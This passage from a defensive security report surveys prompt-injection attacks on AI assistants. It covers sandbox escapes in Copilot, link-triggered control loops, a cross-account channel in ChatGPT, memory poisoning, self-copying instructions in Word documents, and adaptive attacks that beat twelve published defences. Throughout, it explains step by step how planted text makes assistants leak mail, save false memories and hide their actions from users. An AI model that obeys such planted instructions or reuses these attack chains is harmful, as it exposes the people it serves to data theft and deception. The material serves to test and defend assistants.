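5. The attacker types a prompt. It travels through the server and the sandbox and reaches Copilot as the program's output.
6. Copilot carries out the prompt with John's permissions and sends its answer back the same way.

The last two steps repeat until the attacker stops or Copilot reaches its turn limit. John sees only the completed form because the hidden instructions also told Copilot not to mention the program.

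At first, Lahav thought the connection could only take data out. It could carry away any document that Copilot put in the sandbox, but John's mail, calendar and chats hardly ever passed through there. About a week later he realised that the connection could also carry in the attacker's prompts, and Copilot would then search the mailbox and send back what it found. This was possible because the hidden instructions told Copilot to treat the program's output as its next instructions and to return the results to the sandbox.

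*Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, a set of notes on the Black Hat talk, describes an exchange in which the attacker asked what was on the victim's calendar that day, learned of a meeting about acquiring a company, and then asked about that company. Someone writing a planted instruction in advance could have asked for the calendar, but would not have known to ask about the acquisition. According to the notes, Copilot couldn't edit files, which ruled out ransomware.

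Lahav simulated the internet connection to the attacker because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when he recorded the demonstration. He says that everything else was real. Microsoft confirmed the flaw that let code in a container take over the server, and credited him with finding it. The evidence is weaker on how reliably the attack would work, since Lahav gives no success rate for the document and doesn't say how many turns Copilot allowed.

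The attack chain depended on five separate flaws, and Lahav put the work aside for about a month when he couldn't see how to continue. Other attackers could not have copied it without finding those flaws or similar ones. Rubrik's own summary, *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), is less careful and calls the attack "relatively easy to do", which may be true of sending someone a form but not of building the chain.

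The attack gave control of one user's session. Lahav looked for other customers' sandboxes on the server and found none, so Microsoft's separation between customers held. The head of Rubrik Zero Labs said the technique could apply to other assistants (Villamil, 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*). This is plausible for any assistant whose sandbox runs on a server with internet access, although Rubrik demonstrated it only on Copilot. Even after the fix, one of the ReLeak attacks used a different flaw to send data out of Copilot's sandbox.

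A company that searched security advisories only for "Copilot" would have missed ChatMate. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw under Microsoft's service for running containers (isolated software environments) and doesn't mention the assistant. A reviewer should therefore ask the vendor which cloud services the assistant's sandbox runs on and follow their advisories too.

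### Reprompt

The security company Varonis had disclosed a similar loop in January 2026. Its *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The flaw did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft has fixed it.

Reprompt began with a link instead of a document. Many AI services accept links that contain a prompt and submit it as soon as the page opens. The attacker's link pointed to Microsoft's genuine site, so a user who checked the address before clicking would have seen nothing wrong. One click submitted the attacker's prompt in the user's signed-in session.

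The prompt sent Copilot to a page on the attacker's server that contained the next request. Copilot put its answer in the address of the next page it opened, and that page returned another request. In the published example, the server requested, in turn, the user's local time, their location, everything Copilot had learned about them, and a summary of their last conversation. Copilot's ordinary web access carried text both ways, so the attacker didn't have to bypass any restrictions.

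Varonis notes that the server could base each request on earlier answers. If an answer revealed the victim's industry, for example, the next request could ask about something confidential in that industry. The first prompt therefore revealed little about what the attacker would take, and a filter that inspected only that prompt would have missed the later requests. Varonis also says the attacker could take any amount or type of data, but this was limited to what Copilot Personal could find or remember.

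Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web addresses, but it covered only the first web request. Varonis suggests this may have been to save time. A tester who tried to send data out once and saw the safeguard work would have concluded that the route was closed. Each test for data leaks should therefore include several requests in the same conversation.

Closing the chat did not end the attack either. The user's session remained valid, and the exchange with the server continued. A tester can check for this by starting a harmless task that opens a series of pages on the test server, closing the chat halfway through, and seeing whether the remaining requests arrive.

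### Whether remote prompt execution is new

Rubrik calls ChatMate's capability remote prompt execution, after remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. In Rubrik's definition, the attacker repeatedly sends prompts to the victim's signed-in assistant, receives the output and adapts the next prompt, without further action from the victim. Lahav presents ChatMate as the first documented case.

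Reprompt appears to meet the same definition. Lahav acknowledges that adaptive remote control had appeared before and that Reprompt's control loop is "closely related" to his. He argues that ChatMate is new because a person operated it and could ask Copilot anything and read its complete answers, whereas Varonis publicly demonstrated only continuous data theft run by a server. ChatMate also created a connection from a sandbox that should have had none, while Reprompt used web access that Microsoft had deliberately given to Copilot.

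The human operator makes less difference than Rubrik suggests. If a server can choose its next request based on the previous answer, it could also show that answer to a person and send whatever they type. Varonis didn't demonstrate this, but it would be a small addition. Escaping the sandbox is the more important advance, because a vendor's statement that the assistant's code has no network access is then not enough for a company to rule out live control.

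The general idea is also older than both attacks. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had a mock assistant fetch new instructions from an attacker's server. *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024) compared hijacking Copilot to remote code execution, since an attacker with a way in, instructions that take control and a way out can make the assistant act on their behalf. Rubrik can fairly claim the first public demonstration of a person typing prompts into a commercial assistant through an escaped sandbox, but its claim to a new class of attack is much weaker.

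For someone securing an assistant, the difference between the two channels matters more than the name. A tester could have found Reprompt's channel by watching what the web tool sent and received. ChatMate's channel depended on undiscovered flaws beneath the sandbox. An ordinary customer has little chance of finding such flaws and has to rely on the vendor's testing and on limiting what the assistant can reach.

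### A remote-controlled skill in Copilot Cowork

In ChatMate and Reprompt, the model had to follow every new request. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes an attack in which the model had to comply only once, because a program carried out the rest of the attack.

The user asked Cowork to check a contract against a proposal for inconsistencies, using a skill they had found online. The skill included a script that produced a genuine report on the two documents. The script also used a flaw in the sandbox's network restrictions to contact the attacker's server, fetch commands, run them in the sandbox and return the results.

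The sandbox had access to the services connected to Cowork, so the attacker could use them too. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the attacker listed the user's Outlook messages and read a whole email thread about a deal. The attacker could also have accessed SharePoint files, plugin data and the chat history.

This arrangement removes much of the protection that a well-trained model provides. Copilot might have refused one of the ChatMate attacker's prompts, but in Cowork the attacker's commands bypassed the model and went straight to the program, so the earlier calculation of how many requests an assistant will obey doesn't apply. Once Cowork had run the script, only the sandbox and the user's permissions limited what the attacker could do.

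Pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn, but programs already running in the background of the sandbox continued. An employee who noticed something odd and pressed stop would reasonably but wrongly have believed that the danger was over. To test for this, a reviewer can have the assistant start a harmless program that writes the time to a file every ten seconds. The reviewer then presses stop, waits a minute, and checks the file. If it contains times after the stop, the vendor needs to make the button end every process in the sandbox.

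The demonstration used malicious code that the user had installed, so it doesn't show that an email or a PDF could have done the same. PromptArmor says that a planted instruction could also have made Cowork exploit the flaw, which seems likely because Cowork writes and runs its own programs. The user chose the skill by name, but PromptArmor explains elsewhere that Cowork can also select one on its own. Microsoft has since mitigated the flaw. A company should still have someone read the scripts in a skill before employees install it, because the report this script produced would not have made a user suspicious.

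### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

All the channels described so far led to a server on the internet. In September 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed a channel that stayed inside OpenAI's systems and that an attacker could use with only a ChatGPT account.

OpenAI gives ChatGPT's code sandboxes no direct internet access and prevents them from contacting each other. Programs often need extra software packages, so the sandboxes could download them from an internal package store that many accounts shared. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found that a sandbox could also attach text to an item in this store, and a sandbox belonging to another account could read the text moments later. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's description of the result as a "shared clipboard". A sandbox could send larger amounts of data in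 pieces.

The attack combined this channel with a planted instruction:

1. The attacker used their own ChatGPT account to leave a command in the package store.
2. The victim sent an ordinary message in a conversation that already contained the attacker's instruction to check the store.
3. ChatGPT answered the message. It also found the command, which told it to get data from the victim's connected Gmail account.
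4. ChatGPT wrote the email data to the store, and the attacker's account read it.

The victim's answer looked normal, and the only sign of the attack was a "Talked to Gmail" label. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) points out that the label appeared after ChatGPT had already read the mailbox, so it may help an investigator but gives the user no chance to refuse.

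eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver the instruction: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained it, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured) with the instruction in its settings. Check Point's work is good evidence that the channel existed, but because the instruction didn't arrive in a file or an email, it is not good evidence that an injected document could have opened the channel.

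A document might be enough. The abstract of an October talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's sandbox that began with a spreadsheet and ended with data passing between customers through shared infrastructure. A talk abstract is much weaker evidence than a full write-up, but reviewers should include uploaded files when they test the sandbox.

It is also unclear how closely an attacker could have steered the session. Check Point showed a command being sent and answered within one ordinary turn. If ChatGPT checked the store only when the victim sent a message, the attacker would have had to wait for the victim's next message to send a follow-up command. This would have been slower than ChatMate, but the attacker could still have chosen each command after reading the previous answer.

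The exit tests in the previous section would have missed this channel, because nothing reached an outside server. A tester can use two accounts to look for a similar channel. A program in one account's sandbox leaves a marker word in any shared service it can find, and a program in the other account's sandbox looks for that word. A customer will rarely know which internal services to try, so it is worth asking the vendor which ones its sandboxes share, whether a sandbox can write to them, and whether one customer can read what another writes.

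OpenAI has shut down the package store that Check Point used in this attack, which had also caused other problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point says that the break-in and its own finding came from the same shared service, and that it had demonstrated the weakness before the events that led to the break-in.

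Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) described another route out of ChatGPT's sandbox, a hidden internet connection that could send out a user's messages and files. The same connection could give an attacker a remote command line inside the sandbox. As with ChatMate, a path that first looked like a way to steal data could also carry commands, so a reviewer who finds any leak from a sandbox should test it in both directions.

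### The barrier that would have stopped each attack

Each attack worked only if several conditions held, so the vendor could have stopped it in more than one place. For each one, the table lists the barrier that depends least on the model recognising an attack.

| Attack | What it needed | Barrier that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMate | An uploaded document, code execution, flaws beneath the sandbox, a server with internet access, and a model that obeyed program output | Prevent the sandbox from reaching services on its host server |
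| Reprompt | A click on a link, a prompt that ran automatically, and a tool that opened any address | Refuse addresses that the assistant has altered or assembled |
| Copilot Cowork | A malicious skill, a flaw in the network restrictions, and connected services within the sandbox's reach | Block all traffic from the sandbox to outside servers |
| ChatGPT's package store | A planted prompt, a store that accounts shared, and permission to write to it | Make the store read-only for sandboxes |

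For ChatMate, Microsoft could also have prevented Copilot from treating program output as instructions. That would have ended the live control, but the attacker could still have taken any document that Copilot put in the sandbox. Blocking the sandbox's access to its host server would have prevented both. Lahav similarly advises cloud providers to limit what containers can reach on the host's network and to secure internal services as carefully as public ones.

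A rule that lets the assistant open any address the user typed would not stop Reprompt if the product counted text from a link as typed by the user. The product should treat that text as coming from an outsider until the user has seen it and chosen to send it.

A customer can't add any of the barriers in the table but can limit what a hijacked session is able to do. A purchasing team that only needs summaries may not need code execution, and turning it off would have prevented every attack in the table except Reprompt. A team that needs code execution can disconnect the mailbox or require approval before the assistant uses the mailbox. According to eSecurity Planet, ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting requires approval before a connected app performs an action. The company should test whether that includes reading email as well as sending it, because Check Point's attack only needed to read email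 in Gmail.

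## Checking whether the takeover outlasts the session

If an outsider hijacks the purchasing assistant, the employee can often end the attack by closing the chat. But the attack can outlast the chat if the outsider has already stolen the employee's login token, or if the assistant has saved the planted instruction in its memory or copied it into a new document. A company has to test for each of these separately, because fixing one, such as by cancelling the stolen token, doesn't fix the others.

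### How a displayed reply can expose a login token

A planted instruction can't reach the login token by itself, but the chat page runs in the browser that holds the token. Scripts on that page, which are small programs the browser runs, can read much of what the site has stored in the browser. If the page renders the assistant's reply as HTML without removing scripts, anyone who can influence the reply can run a script in the user's signed-in session. This flaw is called cross-site scripting, and it long predates AI assistants.

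Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes a cross-site scripting flaw that Rehberger found in DeepSeek's chat service in 2024. He asked the assistant to list the strings that testers use to look for such flaws, and one of them ran in his browser when the page displayed the reply. At that point he could attack only himself. He then looked through the browser's storage and found that a single token was enough to take over a user's session. He uploaded a text file with an instruction that made DeepSeek produce a disguised script. The browser ran the script, which displayed the token in a pop-up window.

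Rehberger didn't send the token to an outside server, although he notes that this would have been easy to add. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after he discussed it with the company. The case is good evidence that an injected document can lead to a stolen login if the chat page has this flaw.

In a 2026 case, the attacker and the victim were customers of the same company and the victim didn't have to upload anything. The researcher ferreiraklet, in *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, describes a dashboard for managing property businesses, with a chatbot that answered questions about them. The chat page converted a home-made notation in the chatbot's replies into HTML, including elements that could run scripts. A separate part of the service let any signed-in customer edit another customer's business record, because the server never checked who owned it. The attack combined the two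 flaws:

1. The attacker replaced the name of the victim's business with text in the home-made notation.
2. The victim opened the chat and asked an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar for the business.
3. The chatbot looked up the business and included its name in the answer.
4. The page converted the name into active content, and a script read the victim's token from the browser's storage and sent it to the attacker's server.

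The token was valid for 30 days, and an attacker needed only a free account to steal one. The write-up doesn't name the company, so others can't easily confirm the details.

The chatbot in this case repeated a business name, as designed, and did not follow a planted instruction. A model that never followed planted instructions would still have exposed the token, and a classifier that looks for them would have found none. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that the chat page is safe. Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* reports another combination of language-model and web flaws, which let the company's testers get from a low-privileged account to an administrator's.

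### Output encoding and tokens that scripts cannot read

Developers can prevent this with output encoding. Some characters have a special meaning in HTML; "<", for example, opens a tag. Encoding replaces each of these characters with a code that makes the browser display it, so a script appears as text instead of running.

A chat page also needs headings, links and tables, so it can't encode everything. It can instead sanitise the HTML by keeping only a short list of harmless elements, and should do so after the last conversion. In the property dashboard, a filter that removed HTML tags from the chatbot's raw reply would have missed the home-made notation, because it only became HTML later. DeepSeek fixed another flaw of this kind by sanitising the Markdown in its replies, according to N45HT's *Hacking AI with Markdown*. A content security policy can add a second layer of protection by limiting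 which scripts the browser may run.

The developers can also keep the token where scripts can't read it. Both DeepSeek and the property dashboard kept it in local storage, a part of the browser that any script from the same site can read. If the site uses a cookie marked HttpOnly instead, the browser sends the cookie to the site with each request but doesn't reveal it to scripts. The outsider then can't take the token and use it for a month. A script can still make requests as the user while the page is open, because the browser adds the cookie to those requests too, so the site also needs to block the script.

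Some assistants are designed to run the web pages they write so that users can preview them. These previews should run on a separate domain, because browsers keep each site's storage apart. Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-26210* lists a DeepSeek flaw, with a severity score of 8.8, in which scripts ran on a separate domain. It adds that some third parties consider this intended behaviour. A reviewer who sees a script run should check which domain it ran on and whether that domain holds any tokens before deciding how serious it is.

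To check the chat page without writing a script, the tester can ask the assistant to repeat the HTML for a plain button, exactly as written and outside a code block. If a working button appears in place of the text, the page is rendering replies as HTML, and its developers need to find out whether scripts in replies also run. The tester should repeat the test with the same HTML in an uploaded file and in every kind of record the assistant reads, such as a supplier's name. The browser's developer tools show whether local storage contains a token and whether the session cookie is marked HttpOnly.

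### How a planted instruction becomes a memory

Many assistants save facts about the user, such as a preferred writing style, and add them to the context window in later chats. The model saves a fact by calling a tool, so an attacker can plant an instruction to call that tool. Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that ChatGPT received saved memories along with OpenAI's standing instructions. An instruction saved this way can therefore affect every new chat, and the assistant may treat it as the user's own wish.

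Rehberger reported in May 2024 that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more serious demonstration he sent the following month. A web page made ChatGPT's macOS app save to memory an instruction to include an invisible image in its replies, with the user's messages written into the image's address. The app then leaked the current conversation and every later one.

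OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024 by closing the image route, but Rehberger stressed that an untrusted page or document could still write to memory. Masterhacks' *Vulnerabilidad de ChatGPT en macOS podría haber habilitado spyware a largo plazo* quotes OpenAI's guidance that deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it, so users could easily misunderstand how to remove a bad entry.

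In 2025, the security company Tenable found more ways to inject prompts into ChatGPT. One was a link that opened ChatGPT and automatically submitted a prompt, which could ask it to save something in memory. OpenAI released a fix in April, Tenable found in May that the problem persisted, and OpenAI added protections against automatic submission by July, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025).

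The other route got around the separation between ChatGPT and the model that browses the web for it, which Tenable calls SearchGPT. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation, so planted text on a web page could control it but not steal private data from it. Tenable used planted text to make SearchGPT end its answer with an instruction for ChatGPT. ChatGPT later read that answer as part of its own conversation, followed the instruction and updated its memory. In Tenable's demonstration, the new memory made ChatGPT leak private information with every reply. The separation protected the user's data only until ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answer, so the application should have treated that answer as untrusted too.

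OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws by the time Tenable published its findings in November 2025. Several attacks still worked with GPT-5, although Tenable illustrated the memory attack only on the older GPT-4o.

### ZombieAgent

By late 2025, OpenAI had added two restrictions to memory. ChatGPT couldn't use memory in a chat that had already used a connector, and it couldn't open an outsider's web address that came from memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how Zvika Babo got past both:

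1. The user gave ChatGPT a shared file, and planted text in the file made ChatGPT save two rules. Under the first, ChatGPT had to find an email with a certain subject and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. Under the second, it had to save any sensitive information that the user shared.
2. In a new chat, ChatGPT read its memory first and used the email connector afterwards. OpenAI had blocked only the opposite order.
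3. The web addresses for sending out data were in the email, so the restriction on addresses from memory didn't apply.
4. ChatGPT leaked the data and then answered the user.

The user had to share the file only once. The detailed instructions were in an email, so the attacker could presumably have changed them by sending another one and kept directing the assistant, though with a delay.

Radware reported the flaws in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware's timeline lists a 100% success rate for one version but not the number of attempts. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails the agent could open. Like the 2024 fix, this closes a route for sending data out, but a false memory can do harm even when no data leaves. Radware also altered a user's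 stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

### Memory poisoning in Microsoft Copilot and in ordinary marketing

Rehberger got a similar result with Microsoft 365 Copilot, where memory was on by default. The injected document was a biography of Albert Einstein. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one and ended by asking whether it had been helpful. If the user replied "yes" or "no", Copilot silently saved an instruction to leak any password or code the user later typed. Embrace The Red explains that delaying an action until the user's next message often gets it past an assistant's safeguards. A tester who closes the chat after the summary would miss this attack.

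Microsoft fixed the memory flaw in December 2025. In April 2026, its documentation still said that changes to memory left no entry in the audit log, so an administrator could not have found out when a bad memory appeared. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), published in June, describes three safeguards. A classifier checks for planted instructions before Copilot saves anything, a second check compares each explicit request to save a memory with what the user wanted, and the audit log records memory updates. Microsoft gives no figures for how often the first two fail, so a customer should test them.

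Companies already use memory poisoning for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember a business favourably. Many of the prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Microsoft found that the results varied by assistant and over time but didn't report a success rate. All the companies were legitimate businesses, which makes the technique more relevant to the purchasing department, because a supplier that would never steal a rival's prices might still try to make the assistant remember it as the most reliable firm in its field.

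### Documents that carry the instruction into new documents

An instruction can also outlast the session inside a file. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (July 2026), by Håkon Måløy, describes an attack on Copilot in Word. The planted text contains instructions for Copilot to change the document it is writing and to copy the planted text into it. The attack can then spread from the new document to the next one.

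In Måløy's example, Copilot copies a hidden instruction twice. An employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised, and uses it as a source for a financial report. Copilot changes figures in the report and adds the hidden instruction. When a colleague later uses that report as a source for another, Copilot does the same to the second report. The second infection doesn't require the original analysis, because the instruction is now in a document from a colleague.

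According to Smith's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, the attack worked in the published test only if Copilot read an infected file as a source. Receiving or opening the file did nothing. Someone had to attach it, or Work IQ, a Microsoft 365 feature that finds relevant material, had to select it. Copilot then had to follow the file's instruction while writing or editing a document, and somebody had to use that document as a source again. Smith found no evidence in the report of attacks on real organisations.

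Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* that the text can be white on a white page here too. The attack doesn't need access to secret data or a way to send data out, so a company could remove two parts of the lethal trifecta and still end up with wrong figures in its reports.

How far such an instruction spreads depends on how often people reuse documents. Suppose each report becomes a source for two more on average, and Copilot copies the instruction 40% of the time. Each infected document then produces 0.8 new ones on average, and a single original leads to an average of 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4 more infected documents before the spread stops. If Copilot copies the instruction 60% of the time, each document produces an average of 1.2 new ones, and the expected number grows with every round. These rates are invented, but the calculation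 shows that a partial defence could stop the spread, and that automatic selection of sources could restart it by increasing reuse.

Microsoft made two changes after Måløy's report of 6 March. On 3 April it introduced a new editing experience in Word, which stopped his original prompt from working. Six days later he altered financial figures with a different prompt. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day he reproduced the whole attack, including the copying, on the even newer GPT-5.6.

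The attack still worked with altered wording when Måløy published on 28 July, and he withheld the prompt. *AI Worming through Word* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes him as writing that new wording changes the payload "but not the underlying vulnerability". This fits Rahman and Kim's results with reworded attacks. A company should assume that the attack remains possible in its copy of Word until its own tests, with several wordings, suggest otherwise.

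En Klype Salt advises customers to review documents before and after Copilot uses them, but an ordinary read-through won't reveal white text. Word's Document Inspector misses it too, according to Smith, who suggests making a copy, selecting all the text and setting its colour to Automatic. Because this is impractical for every file, a company could instead run a program that holds back any document Copilot produces containing text that matches its background. This would catch the version Måløy demonstrated, but not a visible instruction in a long appendix. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) explains how to turn Copilot off in Word, which is reasonable for teams that rarely use it.

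### Testing a new chat, a new login and a copied file

The obvious responses to an attack are to start a new chat, change the password and delete the document. The table shows what each achieves on its own.

| What the attack left behind | New chat | Sign out and change the password | Delete the injected document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | Still works | Stops working only if the service cancels it | Still works |
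| Poisoned memory | Still acts | Still acts | Still acts |
| Instruction copied into another file | Acts if the assistant reads the copy | Acts if the assistant reads the copy | Acts if the assistant reads the copy |

To check whether the takeover carries over to a new chat, the tester uses a test account and a document containing an instruction to remember something harmless, such as that the user likes summaries to end with the word "heron". They ask for a summary, answer any follow-up question, and send a few more ordinary messages in case a later message triggers the instruction. They then read the list of saved memories, check the audit log for a change, and ask for summaries in new chats.

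The tester should try more than one new chat, because the assistant may not act on a memory every time. If it does so in one chat out of ten, the tester needs 29 independent chats for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester should also return to the original chat, since MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions that persist in a conversation's earlier messages as well as in memory. If the product has scheduled tasks or a skills folder, the tester should check those for anything new.

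To check whether a stolen login token still works after the user signs out, the tester signs in to the test account and copies its token into a second browser profile. They confirm that the second profile works, sign out in the first, and reload the second. If it still shows the account, signing out didn't cancel the token. The tester then repeats the test, changing the password instead of signing out, and again using any option to sign out of all devices. They also note when the token expires.

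The memory test is worth repeating after the new login, because a new password alone may not clear an infected account. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft has since fixed, where cancelling the user's sessions did not necessarily remove the stored instructions.

A tester can check whether an injected instruction could copy itself from file to file by testing the two halves of the attack separately, in a test account whose files nobody else can search. This avoids building a self-copying instruction, which could escape into real documents if the assistant picks its own sources. First, the tester gives the assistant a source document that asks it to add a harmless marker sentence in white text to whatever it writes, and checks whether the new file contains the sentence.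 Second, the tester adds a harmless instruction by hand to a clean document the assistant has written, uses that document as the source for another, and checks whether the assistant follows the instruction.

If the marker appears in 30% of the new files and the assistant obeys the second instruction 50% of the time, roughly 15% of reuses would pass the instruction on. With two reuses per document, each infected document would produce about 0.3 new ones, so the instruction would eventually stop spreading, although some reports could still contain wrong figures. The tester should repeat both tests after saving the file as a PDF, after pasting its text into an email and after uploading it to a different assistant, because employees will do all of these with a real report.

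## Choosing defences that detect or resist planted instructions

A planted instruction does no harm if the assistant ignores it. Vendors try to achieve this by marking outside text so the model can tell it from the user's request, training the model to give some sources more authority than others, and running classifiers that look for planted instructions and block them. These defences can do well against a fixed list of attacks, but they do much worse against an attacker who revises the document to get past them. A company should therefore ask how each defence performs against such an attacker and how much useful work it prevents.

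### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft researchers, is a version of the delimiters described earlier that uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the employee's request after the text of a supplier's PDF, so that the model reads the genuine request last.

Both techniques add only a little text and need no retraining. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how they affect performance on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the ordinary tasks with no defence, 75% with spotlighting and 73% with sandwiching. Completion rates can fall further for weaker models. Spotlighting cut the rate for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 57% to 39%.

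Spotlighting depends on the model following the markers, but Ye and colleagues found that labels influence a model much less than style does. Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, but if an attacker presents the planted instruction as a required step in that task, the reminder doesn't make the model any less likely to follow it.

### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can also train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, and instructions in retrieved documents and tool results carry no authority. During training, the developer gives the model many examples in which these sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranking one. Ahmed and colleagues, who credit the idea to Wallace and others, note that this training improves resistance but requires access to the model itself.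 A company that buys a finished assistant can therefore get this defence only by choosing a product that already has it.

The research system StruQ puts the request and the data in separate fields and trains the model to follow only the request. Meta SecAlign, another research system, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist planted instructions. It completed 73% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 57% for the original Llama, so this kind of training doesn't have to make a model less useful.

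The ranking is harder to apply when a document is supposed to contain instructions. An employee may ask the assistant to fill in a supplier's form following the notes on its second page, or to work through a list of tasks in an email. A model that never takes instructions from documents can't do either job, but one that accepts any instruction that looks like part of the job will also accept a planted one that does, as both assistants did when they solved the hidden sixth problem in Howard's quiz.

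### Classifiers that scan what goes in and what comes out

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on ordinary text and known attacks. It gives each piece of text a score, and the application blocks anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless documents. A classifier can also scan the assistant's output for signs that an attack has worked, such as confidential text in a reply.

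Some detectors test what the text does instead of how it looks. DataSentinel gives a separate model the incoming text along with a secret word to repeat. If the model fails to repeat the word, the detector treats this as a sign that the text has taken control of the model. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, the document probably caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's request. Running the assistant twice is slower and costs more.

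Because nearly all documents are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Ahmed and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 4.8% for a system they tested on chatbots. Suppose a company's assistants read 10,000 outside documents a day, ten of which contain planted instructions. A classifier with the same false-alarm rate that caught nine of the ten would also flag about 480 harmless documents, so only about one alert in 54 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

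The same classifier can also miss attacks because of when it runs. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Adversa AI found in xAI's chatbot Grok. The case shows that a filter may miss an instruction if it reads the text before the assistant transforms it. The application should therefore scan the original file, then scan the text again after each conversion and tool call.

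Chu proves that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. For instance, a classifier that scans incoming email won't detect an instruction that the assistant saved to memory last month. Chu also surveyed research up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that measured attacks that build up across sessions, so a high published score is no evidence that a classifier protects the assistant's memory.

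### How twelve defences fared in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Researchers usually test a defence with a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that this is far too easy, because a real attacker can find out what the defence is and look for a way round it. In October 2025 they reported attacking twelve published defences in this way. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which have a commercial interest in such defences working.

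Each attack repeated the same loop. The attacker proposed some planted text, saw how the defended system responded, kept the most promising versions and revised them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradient-based attacks** used the target model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. This requires a copy of the model, and the researchers used it against only one defence.
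- **Reinforcement learning** trained an attacking model by rewarding it for text that worked. It had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each sample.
- **Automated search** had one model write new versions and another score them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 tries for each task.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

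Eight of the defences were tested against the search on 80 selected AgentDojo cases. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. "Fixed attack" is a standard planted instruction that comes with AgentDojo, and the last column counts only the cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median tries to first success |
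|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Meta SecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

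The other four defences did no better. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case the researchers tried. It also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. The gradient-based attack succeeded against RPO 96% of the time. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model, so their failure is weaker evidence about defending against injected documents.

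Human attackers did even better than the search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on every combination. Of the participants who tried them all, the best succeeded on 75%.

The defences failed for different reasons. The successful attacks on StruQ often imitated system messages, which outrank the user's. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers read like routine office procedures, and a classifier that blocked them would also have to block many genuine ones. The attacker's success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 76% to 95% when the researchers assumed that the attacker knew how MELON worked.

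### What the results say about cost

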